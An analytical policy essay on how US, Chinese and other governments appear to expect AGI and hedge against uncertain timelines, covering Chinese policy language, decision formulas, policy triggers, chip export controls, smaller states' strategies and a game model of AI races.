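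Belief in a shorter timeline may still have played a part in private. According to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which relies on a New York Times report, the administration was debating whether AI could destabilise the economy. People who worry about that presumably expect large effects fairly soon, even if they never mention AGI. The Pentagon's committee on AI futures must give Congress its analysis of the paths to AGI by 31 January 2027, the same day the companies' minimum standards are due. If the committee publishes a date for AGI, outsiders can compare an official American forecast with the government's policies.

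## What China's leaders appear to expect

China's leaders argue about AI in private and publish only the wording they have agreed on, while American officials argue about it in posts, leaks and testimony. No Chinese leader appears to have given a public date for AGI, so outsiders infer the leaders' expectations from speeches, plans, budgets, purchases and the people they choose to meet.

### Signals and how they mislead

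Xi Jinping's speeches matter most, because officials across the country study them and repeat their phrases, but they can support opposite conclusions. In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials. AEI, an American think tank, stresses that state television's headline called for self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes Xi at the same session urging his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

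Chinese plans often repeat phrases from earlier plans, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a phrase reflects what a leader believes or the drafters repeated it out of habit.

A single large budget figure often covers very different things. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic about China's AGI ambitions, points out that the money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

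Purchases of computing equipment and the construction of data centres are also weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing expect of AI. According to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard for demand.

It is easy to read too much into leaders' meetings with technology executives. Xi and Premier Li Qiang both met Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, in early 2025, but the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD. ChinaTalk also notes that an earlier premier courted Jack Ma of Alibaba in 2013, years before regulators cracked down on his company.

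### The record since 2017

The 2030 goal that American officials and companies often cite comes from a plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. Later documents add targets for how widely people use AI.

| Date | Source | Targets | Mention of general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI development plan | Level with leading countries by 2020, major breakthroughs by 2025, the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 | One phrase, about mathematical models and theories |
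| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | None | Stressed its development |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | None | None |
| August 2025 | State Council's "AI Plus" plan | Use of smart devices, AI agents and similar products above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030; an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035 | None |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | AI across industry, science and public services | "Explore" paths towards it |

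Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan* describes the 90 percent target as putting AI into 90 percent of the economy. The State Council's figure refers to the spread of certain products, a much easier target that a country could reach with 2026 models.

The 2017 plan also aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, with 10 trillion in related industries (OECD, *National New Generation AI Plan*). Xi said in July 2026 that the core "smart economy" industries were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). If the two categories match, China met the target four years early and did not need AGI to do so.

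In the same speech, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Trump also compares AI to the industrial revolution, and Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI is a change on that scale. Some Western analysts take such comparisons as a sign that Beijing sees AI as an ordinary technology, but Xi and Trump may differ less about how much AI will matter than their officials' vocabulary suggests.

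### One term for two ideas

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, which is AI that can do many tasks instead of one. Chatbots are already general-purpose, so translating the term as AGI can make a remark about existing products look like a statement of national ambition. Even CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose analysts believe China is pursuing AGI, has translated the term as "General Purpose AI".

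The best-known case is the Politburo meeting of April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The China specialist Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, argues that the term the leaders used meant general-purpose AI, because a later article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, contrasted it with "specialized AI". The article supports this reading less than he suggests, because it also equated general AI with "strong AI" and described it as generalising in a human-like way and solving new problems creatively. Its example, however, was a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, which sounds a lot like the chatbots of that year.

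The same difficulty affects the new five-year plan. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's wording the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is true only if the same Chinese characters meant something else when they were used in 2017. The Jamestown Foundation's account quotes the 2017 phrase as evidence of an AGI goal, but then states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

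For the 2026 plan, "AGI" is probably the better translation. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) reports that the planners separately call for "general-purpose large models" to develop alongside models for particular industries. They therefore had another term for existing systems, and "exploring pathways" suggests a technology that doesn't exist yet. Still, the wording could be left over from older documents. AI Safety in China reads "exploring pathways" as implying neither a near date nor confidence in any one method.

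The reference to AGI in China's five-year plan takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, concludes from this that the drafters probably don't grasp what AGI would mean. That may be so, but the reference may also be short because the plan has to cover so many other subjects, including pensions and ports.

### Three accounts of China's aim

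On 16 April 2026, Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. He also said Chinese industry is competing in efficiency, adoption and robotics at the same time. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want AI uses they can monitor and steer.

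Chan also thinks Chinese leaders don't believe the first country to reach AGI will win everything, though his evidence comes from technologists rather than officials. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a conference in Beijing that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better. A government that agreed with Yao could expect AGI soon and still see no need to reach it first.

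The Jamestown Foundation disagrees with Chan about China's goal, arguing that AGI has moved from a distant research topic to an explicit aim and that the central government sees adoption and frontier research as supporting each other. Its firmest evidence comes from local governments. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and in 2023 published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province offered subsidies, and in 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering five subfields, from robotics to brain-inspired systems.

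The paper's case about the central government is weaker. It argues that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". By that standard, almost any call for scientific breakthroughs would count. The passages it cites from the AI Plus plan concern agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", which a government might want without having AGI in mind.

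CSET makes a better argument for taking the possibility seriously. It says China is pursuing applications and AGI at the same time, and by several routes. One is embodied AI, which learns by acting in the world through robots and other machines. CSET lists leading Chinese scientists who think this is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, a factory full of robots is also an AGI experiment, and an American analyst who watches only for enormous clusters of chips would miss it.

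A third account is that "China" is many actors with different views, and ChinaTalk calls the result a patchwork. Liang has said that DeepSeek's "destination is AGI". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI a certainty and expects superintelligence to follow, but Baidu's Robin Li said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI. Provinces have their own reasons to use the term, because the Politburo has endorsed it and it might attract investment. When the industry ministry planned projects to follow up on the Politburo's statement, it listed general AI beside the metaverse and proposed data centres with 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

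*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, considers four interpretations of China's approach and describes it as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

The patchwork account fits the evidence best, partly because it requires the least evidence. It also allows Chan and the Jamestown Foundation to both be right about the officials they quote. Neither offers evidence that China's top leaders expect AGI by a particular year.

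### Money, chips and laboratories

Spending gives some support to Chan. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four biggest American builders of data centres, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. But company budgets reflect what investors will pay for as well as what anyone believes.

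The state's own effort is clearest in semiconductors. The five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to end reliance on foreign technology, and Chan describes the chip programme as "Manhattan Project-like". Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the domestic AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90 percent. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. This would be useful for AGI, but also for cars, telephones and missiles, and American export controls are enough to explain the effort without any expectation of AGI.

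Beijing's treatment of its AI laboratories doesn't suggest a secret race. Chan found no sign in February 2026 that the government was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent to pool their chips. Officials also still favour open release. In August the state-run Global Times celebrated Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download (Chen and Gu 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). A government that thought such a model could decide the balance of power would presumably want to keep it at home. But open release also suits a country that is behind, because it wins users and undercuts the leader's prices. Laboratories may also hold back their best work.

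### Unwilling or unable?

China might be staying out of a race to AGI because its leaders don't want one, or because it lacks the chips. Chan gives weight to both. He told Congress that Chinese companies work hard on efficiency largely out of necessity, but that the emphasis on robots and factories also reflects policy. He added that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. That gives Beijing a motive to define the contest as one about adoption, whatever its leaders believe.

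The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate argues that chips were never the main obstacle. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough on paper for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them across many small, underused sites. On this view, no one was convinced enough to bring them together. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because the chips belonged to different owners, many were presumably busy serving customers, and the figures are now old.

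Beijing's response to Nvidia's H200 chip is a better test, because Beijing could have had more compute and hesitated. The H200 outperformed Chinese alternatives, and Washington had become willing to let Nvidia sell it to China. Chan argues that a government sprinting towards AGI would have taken as many as it could get. Beijing instead tried to balance imports against the needs of its own chipmakers.

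A simple calculation shows what that choice might reveal. Suppose that importing chips gives a country one unit of compute a year, while shutting them out gives it nothing for four years and then two units a year from its own factories. After *T* years, the totals are equal when

*T* = 2(*T* − 4), so *T* = 8.

With these invented numbers, shutting out imports is the better choice only if the decisive moment is more than eight years away. If the government expects Washington to cut off supplies after two years, it can count on only two units from imports, and the threshold falls to five years. China's caution is therefore consistent with a long timeline, or with a shorter one combined with distrust of the supplier. It is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI will arrive in two or three years and be decisive.

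More evidence should come as the chip shortage eases. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to make 500,000. If most of these chips go into a few very large training clusters, China's earlier restraint is better explained by inability than by unwillingness. The reverse is true if most go to cloud services and factories.

### Fears of losing control

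Chinese officials speak more readily about controlling AI than about AGI. In July 2026 Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said that AI must always stay under human control. His April 2025 call for software and hardware that are "controllable", as the word is translated, was mostly about independence from foreign suppliers. The five-year plan calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, but the only specific risks it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

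Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal, went much further on 16 November 2026, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The China scholar Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a "burst" of intelligence. The article doesn't call for a slowdown, and it may represent the journal's view without signalling a new policy.

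Even so, the article is probably the best evidence so far that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, because people who fear an intelligence explosion must think one is possible. The article gives no date for one. Three days later, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety at a regional summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

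Chinese companies also talk about AI that improves itself. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". To jacquesthibs, such companies now seem to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, although Wu's speech is a clear exception.

### How Chinese writers read the United States

American forecasts reach Chinese readers. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余, 2026), an August 2026 column on the website Sina Finance, relays the prediction in Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI will probably arrive before 2030 and could lead to an intelligence explosion. The column presents the construction of ever-larger computing clusters as the start of a technological contest between states.

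Other writers think the Americans are deceiving themselves. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an essay by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argued that renaming AI does not fix its failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. He sees enormous American investment as a sign of misplaced confidence. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry was more polite, saying it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term. Anthropic's Mythos, by contrast, made a strong impression. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some in China called it a "reverse DeepSeek", meaning that this time the surprise came from the United States.

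The source closest to the leadership presents American policy as industrial competition. An article in Study Times, the newspaper of the party's main training school, explained the five-year plan's "extraordinary measures" by pointing to the subsidies and local production rules in American and European chip laws. As quoted by Trivium China, it described these as ways to compete for "future industrial dominance". Xi's complaint in July about countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI is consistent with this view. Neither the article nor Xi's complaint attributes American controls to an expectation that AGI will arrive soon, although Chan says this expectation became a key rationale for the controls on AI chips.

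Chinese writers can also misread American policy in the way Americans misread China's. An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, treats Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership as part of a strategy to lead in AGI, though the order was about AI in general. The CNAS study recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. CNAS doesn't speak for the US government, but an analyst in Beijing might give its advice as much weight as Americans give to an article in Qiushi.

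## How governments hedge when the date is uncertain

Governments rarely commit to a date for AGI, but they still have to decide what to build, buy and forbid before it arrives. Many of these decisions depend on how bad it would be to guess too early or too late, and on how much warning the government can expect, rather than on a precise date.

### Acting now or waiting for a warning

Suppose a government fears a loss *L*, such as a wave of AI-assisted attacks on its power grid, that will happen with probability *p*. Preparing costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the loss. Preparing beats doing nothing if

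*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

If preparation costs 10 and would halve a loss of 100, it saves 50 if the attacks come, so it is worth buying once the chance of the attacks exceeds 20 percent. A minister who puts that chance at 25 percent and a colleague who puts it at 75 percent should both vote to prepare, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

The government could also wait for a warning and prepare only then. Let *q* be the chance that, if the loss is coming, a warning arrives early enough for the preparation to work, and assume for now that there are no false alarms. The expected costs are

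acting now: *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

waiting: *p*[*q*(*C* + (1 − *e*)*L*) + (1 − *q*)*L*].

At *p* = 0.4, acting now costs 30. Waiting costs 27.2 if *q* = 0.8, because the government will probably get its warning and spends nothing if the attacks were never coming. If *q* = 0.3, waiting costs 35.2. The less likely the loss, the less reliable the warning has to be:

| Chance of the loss | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a timely warning is above |
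|---|---|
| 30% | 42% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 94% |

A government's confidence that it will be warned in time can therefore matter as much as the date. A government with an 80 percent chance of timely warning should act at once only if it puts the chance of the loss above 56 percent. If its chance of warning falls to 30 percent, perhaps because companies stop sharing test results, that threshold falls to 26 percent. This affects the decision about as much as doubling the estimated chance of the loss would.

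False alarms make waiting less attractive. In the example with *q* = 0.8, waiting loses its advantage if the alarm also sounds in more than 47 percent of the cases where no loss is coming. In 2009 Britain and several other European countries had contracts for flu vaccine that took effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. The WHO declared one that June, and the flu proved milder than feared. France, which had ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated about 6 million people. A government that has paid for one false alarm may also be slower to believe the next.

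Nobody knows *p* or *q* for AGI, so a minister can't rely on the formula to make the decision, but can use it to work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change that decision. The formula also treats preparation as just an expense, although some preparations are hard to reverse. A government can disband a testing team, but it can't easily win back a foreign market after its export ban has led customers to switch suppliers. Waiting is worth more when a step is irreversible and better evidence is coming, unless the loss the step is meant to prevent is irreversible too.

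### Policies that depend on the date and policies that don't

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how sensitive they are to timelines and by the kind of evidence that should trigger them.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Technical staff, testing capacity, tracking of AI trends, forums with other countries | Now, whatever the timeline |
| Security and safety measures | When a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines |
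| Research, computing infrastructure and training of specialists | Continuously |
| Help for displaced workers | When wages and employment show the effects, with the machinery built beforehand |

The advice on research is the least convincing. Sarma and colleagues argue that programmes take years to mature and that stopping and starting them is wasteful. Support for research is a good hedge against long timelines, but it still needs an argument for short ones. A doctoral programme that begins in 2027 produces its first graduates in the early 2030s, which is of little use to a country that expects AGI in 2028. A government that also thinks advanced AI will be hard to control might not want to speed up development at all.

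A familiar case for early action is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe and everyone will see who failed. If it arrives in 2050, they will have bought testing laboratories and expertise somewhat early, but these will still be useful. Sarma and colleagues also set out the opposing case, that badly designed rules favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open-source work and weaken defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued, so officials tend to give these harms too little weight.

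They also warn that the argument can justify almost any precaution. In the formula above, raising *L* from 100 to 1 million lowers the threshold for action from 20 percent to 0.002 percent, and a loss that large is easy to imagine. One defence is to rank precautions by the loss each unit of money is expected to avert, *peL*/*C*, and fund them in that order until the budget runs out. The probabilities are still guesses, but an error that inflates them all by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.

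Participants in the 2025 meeting at the US Capitol preferred "no-regrets" actions, which improve preparedness without requiring a confident timeline. The Federation of American Scientists found that the United States had no robust contingency plans for future AI systems that pose systemic risks. It turned the discussion into a list of options that includes independent testing, war games about loss of control, and a coordination hub partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Congress created that centre in 2004, three years after the attacks that showed the need for it. The proposed actions are sensible, but "no regrets" oversells them because the same staff and money could be used for something else.

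### Do triggers work?

For policies that should wait, Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers for reassessment. They suggest, for example, that planners revise their longer-timeline assumptions when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both may be close. If METR's November trend holds, with task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would complete two-week tasks at 50 percent reliability in March 2027 and at 80 percent in December 2027. The proposed trigger doesn't include a reliability level, so an agency that disliked the consequences could choose the stricter one and delay them by nine months.

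The trigger for research automation is harder to observe. METR thought AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If people still do the remaining work at their old speed, a doubling means AI has taken over tasks that used to take at least half of their time. The trigger may therefore already have been met at Anthropic, though outsiders can't check METR's estimate.

Sarma and colleagues themselves doubt that "trip wires" should set off automatic responses. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments. In early 2026 they wrote that AI had passed professional examinations and reached top scores on test after test, yet no single milestone had changed policy dramatically. Alarm over Mythos then led to an executive order within about two months. But officials improvised, and later put export controls on Anthropic's models but not on OpenAI's similar ones. A trigger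 agreed in advance would have helped them treat the two companies alike.

A trigger can also come too late, especially if the preparation takes a long time. If an ability doubles every *D* months and a government needs *t* months to prepare, it should set the trigger at

*dangerous level* × 2^(−*t*/*D*).

Suppose officials worry about AI that can complete a year of work, about 2,000 hours, and need 18 months to prepare. At the current pace, the length of task AI can complete would double five times in those 18 months, so officials would need to start preparing when models reach about 63 hours, which would happen in late January 2027. On METR's slower trend since 2019, with a doubling every 196 days, they could wait until models reach roughly 290 hours. Officials who wait for convincing proof of the dangerous ability will usually have no time left to prepare.

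AGI would make a poor trigger for policy because, as CNAS warns, its emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". CNAS recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and performance thresholds. Narrower abilities, such as breaking into a defended network, are easier to test for and more directly linked to harm.

Bank regulators have found a compromise between automatic rules and discretion. Under the international standards agreed in 2010, national authorities measure how far lending has risen above its long-term trend. A gap of more than two percentage points of GDP signals that banks should start building extra capital. Authorities may decide otherwise, but they are expected to explain why. An AI trigger could work the same way, with a named official who must respond within 30 days and publish the reasons for any decision not to act.

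### Why chip controls depend on the date

Export controls on AI chips are probably the policy that depends most on AI timelines. If AGI is near and will give a decisive advantage, delaying a rival by a year could determine who gains it. If AGI is decades away, the rival has time to develop its own chips, the controls give it a reason to do so, and the exporting country loses sales in the meantime.

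Suppose controls immediately halve a rival's computing power but also make its supply grow by 60 percent a year instead of 40, because it now invests heavily in its own factories. The rival gets back to where it would have been without controls after

ln 2 / ln(1.6/1.4) ≈ 5.2 years.

In year two, the country subject to chip controls has 35 percent less computing power than it would have had without them, and in year ten it has 90 percent more. These numbers are invented, but whenever controls speed up growth, the country eventually overtakes the level it would have reached without them. Restrictions on chip-making equipment are meant to prevent that extra growth. A government that expects AGI late could therefore reasonably sell chips while refusing to sell the machines that make them.

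Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes the current American argument over controls as a dispute about AI that builds its own successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think such AI may be months away and would give the leader a decisive advantage, so they argue that the United States should use its lead in computing now. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and his allies see it as one more step in ordinary development and argue that tighter controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance.

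Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. The permissive one lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. The strict one ends remote access, smuggling and sales of Nvidia's H200.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
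| Permissive | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the American lead in every column. But this comparison assumes that controls have no effect on how fast Chinese production grows, which is the point in dispute. If strict controls are what make Chinese production take off, the American lead in 2030 is 5 times under either policy, and strict controls bring no benefit that year. In 2027 they help whether or not they speed up Chinese production. Someone who expects the decisive moment next year therefore has a much stronger case for strict controls than someone who expects it in the 2030s, a period the estimates don't cover.

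### American chip policy since 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". The following month the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. Sullivan's goal fits a belief in short timelines, though he gave no date.

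Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China. In October 2023 the bureau tightened the rules and required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). Another rule in December 2024 covered more manufacturing equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Holland & Knight (2024) says the rule was meant to reduce the risk that American technology helps China make its own advanced chips.

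The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, and it also covered the trained parameters of some advanced models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that trusted companies from the favoured countries could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside that group, and less than 7 percent in any one country outside it. Exporters had until May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, gave his forecast of transformative AI this decade only after he left office.

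In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. More than a year later, Holland & Knight (2026) reported that none had appeared. The administration also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that America wanted to sell China enough for Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Such a plan takes years to work, so it suits someone who expects a long contest.

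In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made that approach official for a stronger chip. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. The bureau wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities did "not exceed" America's. This aim is far more modest than Sullivan's, and the rule's explanation contains no forecast of AI progress.

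By 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The total exceeds Huawei's planned 2026 output of its newest AI chips. Approvals on this scale are hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is two years away and will decide the balance of power. They are weaker evidence that officials expect AGI late, because revenue may also have motivated them. President Trump had said the government would take a quarter of the proceeds. Some approved chips may also never be sold, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

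Policy changed direction again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, which the earlier rules on shipments did little to prevent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips, far fewer than the 100,000 or more chips that companies use to train leading models. The new rule also formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

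The rule's stated aim is to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in training advanced models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives no date for any AI ability. Unusually, it says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

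In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). These remarks are about how transformative AI will be, and they are compatible with AGI arriving in 2027 or 2040. On 20 November he said that the proper restrictions were in place, although the January rule on the H200 still stood.

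Other events explain the timing of the November rule better than a new forecast does. Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The scandal can't fully explain the timing, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported by August that officials were working on such a rule. Rhodium Group expects policy to keep wavering, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. A country that alternates between the two strategies risks the drawbacks of both, because restrictions give China a reason to build its own chips and the sales in between help it while it does.

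### How countries without frontier laboratories hedge

Most governments can't control when AGI arrives or who builds it, but they can try to secure access to advanced AI, some ability to assess it and some influence over those who control it. They usually do this through national computing centres, alignment with one or both of the leading powers, testing institutes and coalitions.

National computing power is a good investment if AI spreads slowly, since universities and firms can use it for years. It would offer little protection if AGI arrived in 2028, because a country with a few thousand chips would still depend on models trained elsewhere. Aligning with another country can bring access much faster, but that country can withdraw it. When Washington put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company took the models down, and foreign customers had no say.

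The United Arab Emirates has mostly aligned itself with the United States. Its leading AI company, G42, moved away from Chinese equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025 the two governments announced a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and in November the United States authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Emirates also pays for its own open models, which would keep working if relations with the United States worsened. Despite the two countries' close ties, the November 2026 rule restored American licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates.

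Singapore has kept ties with both the United States and China. It hosts American cloud companies, and in 2025 it brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Singapore also funds a programme that develops language models for Southeast Asia and has built versions on open models from both Google and Alibaba. If either country cut off access to its newest systems, Singapore could keep using the models it had already downloaded. Open Chinese models trail the leading American ones by perhaps four to eight months, which is a small disadvantage if AI advances slowly but could be a serious one if AI is rapidly improving itself.

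The November rule has made Singapore's position harder. Singapore and four other countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil) now need American licences for advanced chips because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Singapore can therefore still get computing power easily if American companies own it. The Singaporean government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

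Both strategies are weakest in the case that most worries forecasters with short timelines. If the United States came to believe that AGI was months away and would be decisive, it would have its strongest reason yet to keep the best models and chips at home, despite any promises to its partners. An ally that expects AGI soon should therefore want commitments that are hard to break, such as data centres on its own soil and copies of models that it can run itself.

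Testing institutes are cheap by comparison and useful on any timeline. Britain's institute tested Mythos while the European Commission was still discussing access. The institute's expertise seems to have helped, since a company benefits when skilled testers examine its model. Smaller countries can share the work through an international network of testing institutes, whose founding members in 2024 included Singapore, Kenya and Canada.

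Coalitions can also bargain with supplies the leading powers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch and South Korean governments could ask for guaranteed access to advanced AI in return for steady supplies. They would do better to ask early, because a country that already had AGI might soon find ways to do without those supplies.

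## How differing beliefs drive or restrain a race

When one state restricts chips or builds enormous data centres in case AI turns out to be transformative, its rivals' response depends on what they believe about AI and on what they think the first state believes. A simple game shows how these beliefs affect the response.

### A race between two states

Suppose that two states each choose between racing to build the most powerful AI and restraining themselves, and that each gives probability *p* to AI being transformative. If it is, a state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, each loses 4, because they have cut corners on safety without getting ahead. If both restrain themselves, each gains 2. If AI turns out to be ordinary, racing wastes 1 and restraint costs nothing. The numbers are invented, but they give each state these expected payoffs:

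| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 11*p* − 1 | −3*p* − 1 |
| Restrain | 2*p* | −10*p* |

Racing is better against a restrained rival if the probability *p* is above 1/9, and against a racing rival if *p* is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. A state should therefore race whatever its rival does if it puts *p* above 1/7, and restrain itself whatever its rival does if it puts *p* below 1/9. In the narrow range between, each state would race only if the other didn't.

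When *p* is above 1/7, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. At *p* = 0.5, each expects to lose 2.5 by racing, whereas mutual restraint would have gained each of them 1. The threshold is low enough that a state could race even if it thinks AI will probably be ordinary.

Now suppose that powerful AI is hard to control. If one state races alone, it gains only 1 and its rival still loses 10. If both race, each loses 8.

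| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 2*p* − 1 | −7*p* − 1 |
| Restrain | 2*p* | −10*p* |

Restraint is now always the better reply to restraint. Racing is the better reply to racing if *p* is above 1/3, so above that point each state races only if it expects the other to. If a state puts the chance of its rival racing at *q*, it should race when

3*pq* > 1.

A state that puts the probability of transformative AI at *p* = 0.4 should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 83 percent likely to race. At *p* = 0.9, that threshold falls to 37 percent. A stronger belief in transformative AI therefore makes restraint more fragile, even between two states that both think a race would be a disaster.

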